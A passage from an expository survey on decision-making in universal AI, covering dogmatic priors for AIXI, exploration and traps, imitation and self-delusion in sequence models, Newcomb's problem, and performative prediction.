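The result is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some weight through ξ. With ε = 0.01, ν has 99% of the total weight and ξ has 1%. While the system follows π, both parts make the same predictions, so no observation can change these weights. A deviation has a 99% chance of ending all reward and a 1% chance of leading to a value of at most 1, so its expected value is at most 0.01. The system therefore follows π as long as π's expected value is more than 1% of the highest possible reward.

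The dogmatic mixture predicts almost as well as the original. Each environment has 1/200 of its former weight, which adds at most 7.6 bits to the bound on the total extra log loss over an infinite sequence. But choosing actions with the mixture can give worse results than tossing a coin. In Leike's example, a system earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy π gets every third bit right and the others wrong, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior follows π and earns 1/3 per bit on average, while random guessing earns 1/2.

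Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for a system with a finite lifetime. Each program has a secret key that may reverse the system's choice between two actions at each step, and all keys are equally likely. The forecasts averaged over the keys are the same whatever the system does, so every policy counts as optimal. For AIXItl, the time-limited version, Leike adds a language in which every program would overestimate its own performance if arithmetic contained a contradiction. Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl cannot certify any program.

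These results also undermine other claims that AIXI is optimal. Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring a system's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI gets the highest score if it and the measure share a prior, but if their priors differ, it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards what that policy does and punishes everything else. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" that depends on the choice of language.

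It is hard to find a rule that excludes dogmatic priors, even if nobody would choose one on purpose. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank languages by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he was looking for does not exist. One could instead accept only languages with short translators to and from some standard language, but one would still have to choose the standard, and the rule might not exclude the dogmatic priors anyway. By Leike's count, programs in the ordinary language need only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one with ε = 0.01, and the translator in the other direction is short if π is simple.

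Restricting the mixture is more effective, as in Veness and colleagues' result for environments where the system can always return to earlier states. If these environments also have finitely many states and the horizon grows without limit, exploring the whole environment takes up a shrinking fraction of the horizon, and a system that maximises expected reward under the mixture is asymptotically optimal. With a fixed horizon, a dogmatic prior can lock in a policy even in these environments.

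### Adding exploration

A system can also explore more than its expected reward justifies. The simplest method is to take a random action now and then, but this fails in general environments. Cohen and colleagues point out that if a system does so with probability 1/t at step t, it may miss an effect that appears only at ever longer intervals. Single random actions also rarely lead to a reward at the end of a long path. Leike shows that an asymptotically optimal system has to explore for a whole horizon at a time, infinitely often.

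BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, does this by finding, at each point, the plan with the highest expected *information gain*, meaning the expected KL divergence between its weights after the plan and its weights now. If that gain exceeds a threshold, BayesExp follows the plan for a whole horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. The threshold falls towards zero over time. In the example with two arms, one pull of B has an expected information gain of 0.47 bits, so BayesExp tries B once the threshold is below that. Lattimore proved that BayesExp's average shortfall in value goes to zero if the horizon grows more slowly than the system's age.

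The alternative is Thompson sampling, the method that Wen and colleagues used for bandits. In its general form, the system draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a whole horizon, and then draws again. If it draws a new environment every round in the two-arm example, it takes ten rounds on average to try B, and if B gives no reward, it loses 0.5 once.

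Leike proves that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling goes to zero in every environment of the mixture, with no condition on the horizon. Intuitively, if the system draws an environment that overestimates a policy's rewards, it tries that policy and earns less than predicted, so the environment loses weight. If an environment underestimates the best policy's rewards, it loses weight when the system draws a more accurate one and earns more than the first one predicted. The true environment never loses all its weight, so such draws keep happening.

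However, a system that is optimal in the long run can lose a lot of reward early on. Leike gives an example in which one arm gives a reward slightly below 1, one of n other arms gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose the first arm gives 0.999 and there are 1,000 others. A system that maximises expected reward over 1,000 rounds stays with the first arm and gets 1 less in total than if it had always chosen the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 500. After that it gets only 0.001 more per round than the first arm gives, so it needs about half a million more rounds to make up the loss.

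### Traps

Exploration can also do permanent harm. Asymptotic optimality does not count this harm, because it compares the system only with the best policy from its current position. Once the system has gone through the wrong one of Legg's two unmarked doors, every action is equally useless, so any action counts as optimal. If the system can always recover from its mistakes, asymptotic optimality makes the average regret per step go to zero, under mild conditions on the discounting. No system can guarantee this when mistakes may be permanent.

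Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal system will eventually enter any trap that stays within its reach. Their proof uses what they call the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose a system has tried any computable course of action, such as walking to the edge of a cliff and jumping, n times without finding anything good. There is a computable environment that matches everything the system has seen so far, but in which the next attempt leads to the maximum reward forever. A system that never made this attempt would fall short of the best value in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after every attempt, so the system must try the course of action infinitely often, as long as opportunities keep arising.

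If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the system, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1%. The system can survive forever only if it eventually runs out of opportunities to make such attempts. Cohen and colleagues call a system with no such opportunities left "incapacitated", because a capable system in the real world nearly always has some way of destroying itself.

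The theorem assumes that the true environment does not forever offer rewards close to the maximum, since a system already receiving such rewards would have no reason to explore further. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and a related design called Inq try everything even without this assumption. The theorem covers the limit of infinite time and does not establish how soon the damage happens.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although he knew he might be missing a great deal. A sensible system may similarly prefer to leave some of its off-policy predictions untested, so the paper describes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring as reasonable.

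Cohen and colleagues' own proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person. The probability that Mentee lets the mentor choose an action depends on how much Mentee expects to learn from doing so. They prove that, for systems with a bounded horizon, Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and the probability of handing over control goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal systems. But the guarantee is weak if the mentor is poor. Mentee may never find out that arm B yields 0.9 if the mentor never pulls it, and Mentee will fall into traps if the mentor does.

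### Taxi routes with detours

A predictor trained on other people's actions has a similar gap, because the data leave out whatever those people avoid. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this with Manhattan taxi rides in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They took the start and end points of real rides and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next turn (such as "north" or "east") from the destination and the turns so far. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

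The turn that a model rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time. Taking that turn repeatedly usually produced the shortest route to the destination, so the predictor could be used as a navigation system.

Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each intersection, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with another legal one, and the model had to continue from there. Without detours, the model trained on shortest paths completed 99% of its rides. It completed about 69% when they replaced 1% of the turns, and about 8% when they replaced 10%. The model trained on random walks still completed 97% when they replaced half the turns, and 74% when they replaced three quarters.

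The difference fits the distinction between on-policy and off-policy forecasts. A driver on the shortest path never makes a wrong turn, so shortest paths contain no examples of how to recover from one. Random walks are full of odd turns, but this wide coverage did not give the third model an accurate map either. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by each model's predictions, and none of the maps had much in common with Manhattan. They included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

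A high rate of legal turns is weak evidence of an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the columns are full. If each column can hold 1,000 disks, a predictor that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of 1/7 still predicts a legal next move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. So although perfect next-step forecasts would be enough to recover the rules, nearly perfect ones may not be.

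Other researchers have used the taxi test for this reason. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses it to find impossible routes that are hard to detect from next-step predictions alone. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a harder version, in which each detour is the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, provided the goal can still be reached. With a detour probability of 75%, a newer model reached the goal on 63.6% of 10,000 rides, made an illegal move on 25.6%, and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%.

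That work also looked inside the model to see why it failed. A single forced move did not immediately disrupt the model's internal record of its position. But repeated detours took it further from the goal, with a median distance of about 30 moves after 60 moves, and the record became less reliable on these long, unlikely rides. Correcting the record helped the model recover, which suggests that it had lost track of its position.

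### Language models that choose greedily

A system may also fail to explore even when it can state the right reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave bandit problems to three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open language models that Google released in 2024. The prompt described a room with coloured buttons, listed the buttons pressed so far with their rewards, and asked for a short explanation followed by a choice. Each model played 64 problems with 10 buttons and 64 with 20, with 50 steps per problem.

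With 10 buttons, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried only 40% on average, and the two larger models (9 and 27 billion) tried 65%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten steps and returned to the best ones they had found. When Schmied and colleagues stopped them from writing out their reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the 10 buttons. The models still earned far more than random choice but did worse than a standard bandit method that adds a bonus for buttons it has rarely tried.

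Staying with a good button is not always a mistake. In the two-arm example, the system acts correctly on its beliefs and stays because the horizon is short. In these tests, however, the models often failed to act on their own reasoning. Their explanations were correct in 87% of cases, but even then they chose the greedy action, the button with the best rewards so far, 64% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

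The smallest model also tended to repeat the most frequent action in its input. When Schmied and colleagues gave it a history in which one button appeared many times, it chose that button in 96% of cases, even if the rewards were low. The largest model did so in only 14% of cases. The researchers suspect this tendency comes from training on text, where copying a frequent pattern often gives the best prediction.

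They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, reinforcing explanations that led to high-reward choices. The models explored more and acted on their reasoning more often, though their exploration was still not optimal. The experiments cover only small and medium-sized models, so they do not show how far the gap between reasoning and action persists in the much more capable models of 2026.

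## Seeing an action versus choosing it

A system may mispredict the effects of an action because it has never taken that action. It may also mispredict the effects of an action that appears thousands of times in its data, if the people who took the action had information that the system lacks.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. People look at the sky before they go out, and carry umbrellas on 90% of wet days and 4.3% of dry ones. A system that cannot see the sky has a record of 1,000 days.

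| | Wet days | Dry days | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an umbrella | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| Without an umbrella | 30 | 670 | 4% |
| All days | 300 | 700 | 30% |

Among people without umbrellas, the chance of rain is about 0.04. For someone who loses 1 by carrying an umbrella and 4 by getting wet, carrying one is better when the chance of rain is above 0.25. If the system takes 0.04 to be the chance of rain when it chooses to leave its umbrella at home, it will leave it there. But its choice does not change the chance of rain, which is still 0.3, so it should carry the umbrella. Leaving it at home loses an average of 0.2 more a day.

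The 4% figure is correct as a forecast about other people, so a longer record would only confirm it. The system could detect its mistake by recording its own days separately, because it would rain on 30% of the days when the system left the umbrella at home.

### Conditioning and intervention

To *condition* on an action is to consider only the cases in which it occurred. An *intervention* sets the action by choice, so that the action carries no information about its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(a) for an intervention that sets the action to a. Let s be a hidden state of the world that the action does not affect, such as the day's weather. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the probability of an observation o in the two cases as

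$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_s P(o \mid s, a)\, P(s \mid a) , \qquad P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(o \mid s, a)\, P(s) .$$

The formulas differ only in the probability of the hidden state. For someone without an umbrella, the chance of rain is 4% under conditioning and 30% under intervention.

Calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. The table would look the same in a world where umbrellas caused rain, and there, leaving the umbrella at home would reduce the chance of rain to 4%. No one could tell the two worlds apart using only a record of what people did and what followed.

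The record is misleading because of a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome. An approaching storm makes people carry umbrellas and also makes it rain. If the system could see the sky as well as people do, it could compare days with the same sky. Knowing whether someone carried an umbrella would then not improve its prediction of rain, so conditioning on the action and intervening on it would give the same prediction.

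AIXI avoids the mistake because its mixture assigns no probabilities to AIXI's actions, so choosing an action never changes the weights of the candidate environments. The mistake becomes possible when a single model predicts both actions and observations, as a language model does when it predicts both sides of a conversation.

### Sequence models that take their own actions as evidence

One way to build a system that acts is to train a sequence model on records of an expert at work, then sample each action from the model's prediction of what the expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail even if the model predicts the expert perfectly.

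The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that predicts the expert's actions without information about the prize's location gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Once the expert has opened a box, the model correctly predicts with certainty that it contains the prize.

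Now the model acts in the expert's place. It picks a box at random, adds this action to its history, and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%. In the records, the location of the prize caused the expert's choice of box, so the choice was evidence of where the prize was. The model draws the same inference from its own choice, even though that choice was random. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

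In general, let θ be the hidden fact that the expert knows. After an action a and an observation o, the model's belief about θ is proportional to one of these products:

$$\text{conditioning:}\;\; P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a) , \qquad \text{intervention:}\;\; P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a) .$$

The factor P(a | θ) is the evidence that an expert's action would provide. It does not belong in the calculation when the model chose the action itself.

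Over many steps, this extra factor can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues describe a bandit with five arms, one of which pays on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. At the start, each arm has a 20% chance of being the best. After the model pulls an arm once, the formulas give that arm these chances:

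| Result of the pull | Conditioning | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 82% | 43% |
| No reward | 33% | 8% |

With conditioning, the model becomes more confident in an arm after pulling it, even when the pull gives no reward. This would be reasonable if the model had watched an expert pull the arm, because the expert probably had a good reason. But when the model chose the arm at random, the added confidence leads it to repeat the choice. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. With conditioning, the model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of these it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five rewards. With intervention, it found the best arm in all three. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the table explains why the two methods differ.

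The remedy is to update beliefs about θ only on observations. The model can then use Thompson sampling, drawing a value of θ from its beliefs and acting at each step as the expert would if that value were true. Under broad conditions, the model's policy converges to the expert's.

A trained neural network usually has no separate belief about θ to correct, so Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called *counterfactual teaching*. The model forecasts the expert's action, then draws its own action, which is added to the history. An expert who knows θ then reveals what they would have done, and the model's forecast is scored by log loss on that answer. Since the model's actions in these histories were drawn without knowledge of θ, it learns to treat them as uninformative about θ. It learns to predict observations with ordinary log loss.

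This method requires an expert who can respond to the model's actions. With only recordings, training fails as soon as the model departs from the recorded action, because nobody knows what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that contains the model's action does not help, because the hidden fact may be different there. More recordings would not solve this either, so one has to assume something about the hidden fact. For example, *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) assumes that the hidden fact affects how the environment behaves, and trains a second model to infer it from that behaviour. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), several methods assume that the expert sees the whole hidden context and that this context stays fixed throughout a task.

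Ortega and colleagues note that the problem does not arise when there are no hidden common causes. If a label on each box showed its contents, the model could learn to open the one with the prize. They also expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains, where observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

### Do trained models still make this mistake?

Language models learn from text by people who knew things they didn't write down, so the models may be prone to self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses the menu has cheeseburgers. When a customer corrects it, it replies that the menu has tacos, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. The assistant treats its own guess, which is now part of the conversation, as if someone who knew the menu had written it.

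Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related effect in real models. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and had the model add that word's number to a running total. To test the effect of earlier mistakes, they replaced the model's past answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so a wrong total carried over from earlier turns did not by itself make later turns count as wrong.

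Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but errors in the history still made them worse. In thinking mode, where they reason at length before answering, the Qwen3 models did not get worse even when every past answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to succeed at a task rather than continue a text in the most likely way, and these models do not refer back to earlier answers when they reason about a new turn.

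This is not a direct test of self-delusion, because the list contains everything needed for the right answer. One could see the writer's reliability as the hidden common cause, since in ordinary text a page full of errors suggests that more will follow, but the experiment does not show that the models make this inference. The effect also depends on the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a written counter that only went up by one each turn stayed reliable where the running total had failed.

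In bandit experiments, Schmied and colleagues found that their smallest model tended to copy the most frequent button, which resembles the repetition in the five-armed example. Reinforcement learning halved this tendency, from 70% to 35% of choices, in histories where the button appeared up to ten times in a row, but it remained strong after many repetitions. They also trained the model to imitate a standard bandit algorithm from 32,000 recorded runs, and it then performed about as well as the algorithm. This agrees with the concession by Ortega and colleagues, because the algorithm chose using only past actions and rewards, all of which the model could see, so there was no hidden common cause.

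Imitators can also fail because of something they do see. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) discusses the standard example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings of human drivers and can see the brake indicator. The indicator is on while the driver brakes, so the car may learn to brake when the indicator is on instead of when there is an obstacle.

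### Models told to achieve a high return

Sequence models can also learn from records of mixed quality. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns to predict the next action from the history and the total reward that followed, called the *return*. To make it act well, the user enters a high return, and the model takes the action that usually preceded such a return.

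Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example in which this fails even with unlimited data. One action always earns 1. A gamble earns 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A third action is another bad gamble, which never earns exactly 1. The training data contain all three equally often. Among the runs that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the first gamble and won. A model told to earn 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

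$$\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times (-2.5) \;=\; -0.17 .$$

Selecting the successful runs removes every run in which the gamble lost. A model that copies the gamblers' action can still lose. This failure comes from conditioning on a later event as though the model could choose it. Nothing hidden influenced the choice of action in the data, so the failure can occur even without hidden common causes.

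Paster and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reliably reach a goal if and only if the environment behaved with its usual probabilities in the runs that reached that goal. This condition holds in an environment without chance, where the same actions always have the same result, and most standard tests at the time were nearly of that kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists two further conditions for finding the best policy this way. The data must cover expert behaviour, and each return must correspond to a single best action.

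Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the runs into groups so that knowing a run's group does not help predict how the environment responds to an action. In the gambling example, each group could contain the runs with the same action. ESPER then replaces each run's return with its group's average, so a lucky gamble counts as −2.5. The table compares ESPER with a return-conditioned model and CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. The highest possible average is 1 in every task.

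| Task | Conditioned on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Developers of language models use a similar method when they collect a model's answers, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this can't lower the success rate if the model learns the successful behaviour exactly. The proof is short for a single choice. Let Q(a) be the success rate of action a and V the average success rate before training. By Bayes' rule, imitating the successes multiplies the probability of each action by Q(a)/V. The new success rate is therefore

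$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Q^2\right]}{V} \;=\; V + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{V} ,$$

where the mean and variance are over the actions taken before training. The gain may be tiny. If a model chooses equally often between two actions with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, its success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%.

The gambling model is consistent with this theorem. If success means earning exactly 1, the model succeeds 83% of the time, up from 50% in the data. Its average return is poor because this definition of success ignores the size of the losses. Russo shows that the average return can't fall if each run counts as a success with probability equal to its return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

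A common alternative is to count only runs whose return exceeds some threshold. In Russo's example, one arm nearly always returns about 0.9, while 99 volatile arms average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable arm passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile arm 30%, so imitating the successes favours the reliable arm. With a threshold of 0.99, the reliable arm passes only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile arm 6%, so imitating the successes favours the volatile arms. These results are for exact conditioning, and Russo did not test trained agents.

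### Newcomb's problem

The umbrella mistake comes from using statistics about other people's choices to make a choice without the information they had. Philosophers disagree about a harder case, in which a person's own choice is evidence about something it cannot affect. Robert Nozick published the best-known example, *Newcomb's problem*, in 1969.

A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A person can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already forecast this choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted the person would take that box alone.

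*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the highest expected utility when one conditions on the action. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the highest expected utility when one treats it as an intervention. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice people make, and utility is the money won. Conditioning gives

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000 , \qquad \text{both: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000 .$$

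If the action is an intervention, it does not change the probability p that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p, and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Causal theory therefore recommends taking both boxes, while evidential theory recommends taking one.

The case for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. The person can no longer change the forecast, so causal theorists argue that the choice should not change the person's belief about the contents.

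The argument for taking only one box is that the choice is evidence of whether the million is there. If people who take one box usually find the million, someone about to take one box has good reason to expect it, whether or not the choice causes it to be there. People who reason this way also end up richer. Many philosophers accept this and still hold that taking both boxes is rational. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

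Everitt and colleagues argue that milder versions are common, since employers try to predict whether staff will be trustworthy and a predictor may be able to read an AI system's source code. With these prizes, the two theories disagree as soon as the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

Newcomb's problem has a counterpart in which causal theory looks better. A parasite makes people like cats and makes them ill. Someone who may be infected can pet a kitten, which is pleasant. Petting it is evidence of infection, so under evidential theory they should not pet it. But refusing would not cure an infection, so under causal theory they should pet it.

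Evidential theorists reply with the tickle defence. A person who feels the urge to pet the kitten already has the evidence of infection, and acting on the urge adds nothing to it. The same reasoning keeps an evidential system from making the umbrella mistake. A system that can't see the sky chooses the same way on wet and dry days, so its choice is no evidence of rain. The defence is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, where the forecast is correlated with the final choice itself.

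### Sequences of decisions

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to a system that alternates between actions and observations for a fixed number of steps. As in AIXI's formula, the system works backwards from the last step, but it has to decide what counts as evidence about the hidden state s. If h is the history, a the next action and π the whole plan for the remaining steps, there are three versions:

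- *action-evidential* theory uses P(s | h, a);
- *policy-evidential* theory uses P(s | h, π), so it also counts what the system would do in situations that may never arise;
- causal theory uses P(s | h).

Causal decision theory has only one version because future interventions give no evidence about the hidden state, whether the system considers a single action or a whole plan.

In all three versions, past actions count as evidence. Even under causal theory, a person who petted a kitten yesterday should take this as a sign of infection today, because a parasite may have influenced that decision. Ortega and colleagues can still treat a model's past actions as interventions, because the location of the prize had no influence on the model's random choice of a box.

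The table gives the recommendations in five problems.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | no contract, one box | no contract, one box | contract, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
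| Kitten with a doctor | see the doctor, don't pet | no doctor, don't pet | see the doctor, pet |

The contract costs $300,000 and imposes a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. A causal system will sign it before the predictor makes the forecast, because signing can still affect the forecast. It then takes one box and ends up with about $700,000, while an evidential system gets about $1 million without a contract.

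In the next version, the system may look into the opaque box before choosing. An evidential system refuses, even though looking is free. It would take both boxes once it knew the contents, so looking is evidence that the opaque box is empty. In the earlier two-door example, by contrast, information was worth paying for.

In the last problem, a doctor can detect and remove the parasite for a fee, and the person may meet a kitten later. A policy-evidential system treats the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. An action-evidential system draws that conclusion only when it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor first.

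Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by who "wins", meaning who gets the most utility. On this standard, causal theory fails in the Newcomb problems and evidential theory fails in the kitten problems, so they accept neither. This verdict makes sense if one asks what would happen if a person decided by a different method, which would change the forecast in Newcomb's problem but not who has the parasite. Comparing average results would favor evidential theory in both cases, because people who take one box are richer on average than people who take both, and people who refuse to pet kittens are healthier on average than people who pet them. Everitt and colleagues add that neither theory, in this form, covers purely logical connections, such as the one between two copies of a program in a prisoner's dilemma.

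An evidential system also has to learn its probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI whose universal mixture predicts actions and observations together. After each action, the system gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it, so it follows a form of action-evidential theory. They prove that the system can fail in a trivial environment where every observation repeats the last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the mixture assigns to the correct observations shrinks to zero, whereas AIXI's own mixture keeps it above a fixed positive number. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1 lets the system learn any deterministic environment, but it is unknown whether this also works in environments with chance. The failure requires a sequence of actions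 that no program can compute, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the system would ever choose one.

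## Predictors that are part of what they predict

Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it forecasts failure, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. If it forecasts survival, they leave their money in the bank and it fails with probability 0.05. Published forecasts of a 95% or a 5% chance of failure would therefore both be accurate. Both have an expected log loss of 0.29 bits, so one can't choose between them on accuracy, but depositors have a strong reason to prefer the 5% forecast because publishing it makes the bank much less likely to fail.

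Both forecasts stay accurate when people act on them, so both meet the sixth condition of the argument from prediction to action. But publishing a forecast is itself an action, so a newspaper that cares about the depositors should choose between them by comparing the consequences of publishing each.

Rewarding the newspaper for accuracy can make matters worse. Suppose the bank has a 99% chance of failing if the newspaper forecasts failure. Announcing 99% has an expected log loss of 0.08 bits, against 0.29 for announcing 5%, so the newspaper scores better with the forecast that ruins the bank. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest forecast gets the best expected score, but this is guaranteed only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

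### Stable and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions *performative* when they influence what they predict. One of its examples is a lender that charges high interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also change where people drive, and crime forecasts change where the police go.

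Let θ stand for the settings of a predictor, ℓ for its loss, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on its forecasts. In the terms of the previous section, D(θ) is the result of an intervention that sets the predictor to θ. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a predictor can be the best:

$$\text{stable:}\;\; \theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\, \ell(z;\theta) , \qquad \text{optimal:}\;\; \theta_O = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta) .$$

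A predictor is *performatively stable* if no other predictor has a lower loss on the data the first one brings about. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each predictor is evaluated on the data it brings about. Both forecasts about the bank are stable. If the bank has a 99% chance of failing after a forecast of failure, only the 99% forecast is optimal.

Sometimes there is no stable forecast. Suppose a road jams exactly when the forecast chance of a jam is below 1/2, because a forecast of 1/2 or more keeps drivers away. Retraining the predictor on the latest data will then produce forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 1/2, although the road never jams when drivers see that forecast.

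Even where a stable forecast exists, it may not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. For example, a forecast of 1/2 + θ might make the true chance 0.7 + 0.2θ.

| Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (ignores its own effect) | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

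The optimal forecast is six or seven points too high. The higher forecast moves the coin's actual probability further from 50%, which makes the coin easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error.

Retraining leads to the stable forecast in this case. A predictor that starts at 70% moves to 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens in general if the data respond weakly enough. Let ε be the most that the distribution of data can shift when θ changes by one unit, let γ measure how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and let β limit how fast its slope can change. If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The theorem doesn't cover the bank, because a small change in the forecast can set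 off a run.

They also prove that stable and optimal points lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When ε is large, this bound allows the points to be far apart. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is 1/2 + 0.8d when the forecast is 1/2 + d, each retraining reduces d by a fifth. The forecast therefore approaches 50%, where the expected squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 100% would make heads 90% likely and have an expected squared error of only 0.1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) identifies the general range of ε in which retraining can converge to the predictor with the highest loss.

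Stricter tests of accuracy do not remove the difficulty. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes and whose forecasts no efficient computation can distinguish from the true outcomes. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers look for algorithms whose models work well on the distribution that the models induce. A model can meet that goal even if the distribution is bad for the people in it.

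### A medical model that keeps its accuracy and harms patients

In medicine, a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts by influencing treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who benefit less from it.

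Suppose half the patients have a fast-growing tumour and half have the other kind, and the treatment helps only against the fast-growing kind. The survival rates here are invented for illustration.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Survival overall | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

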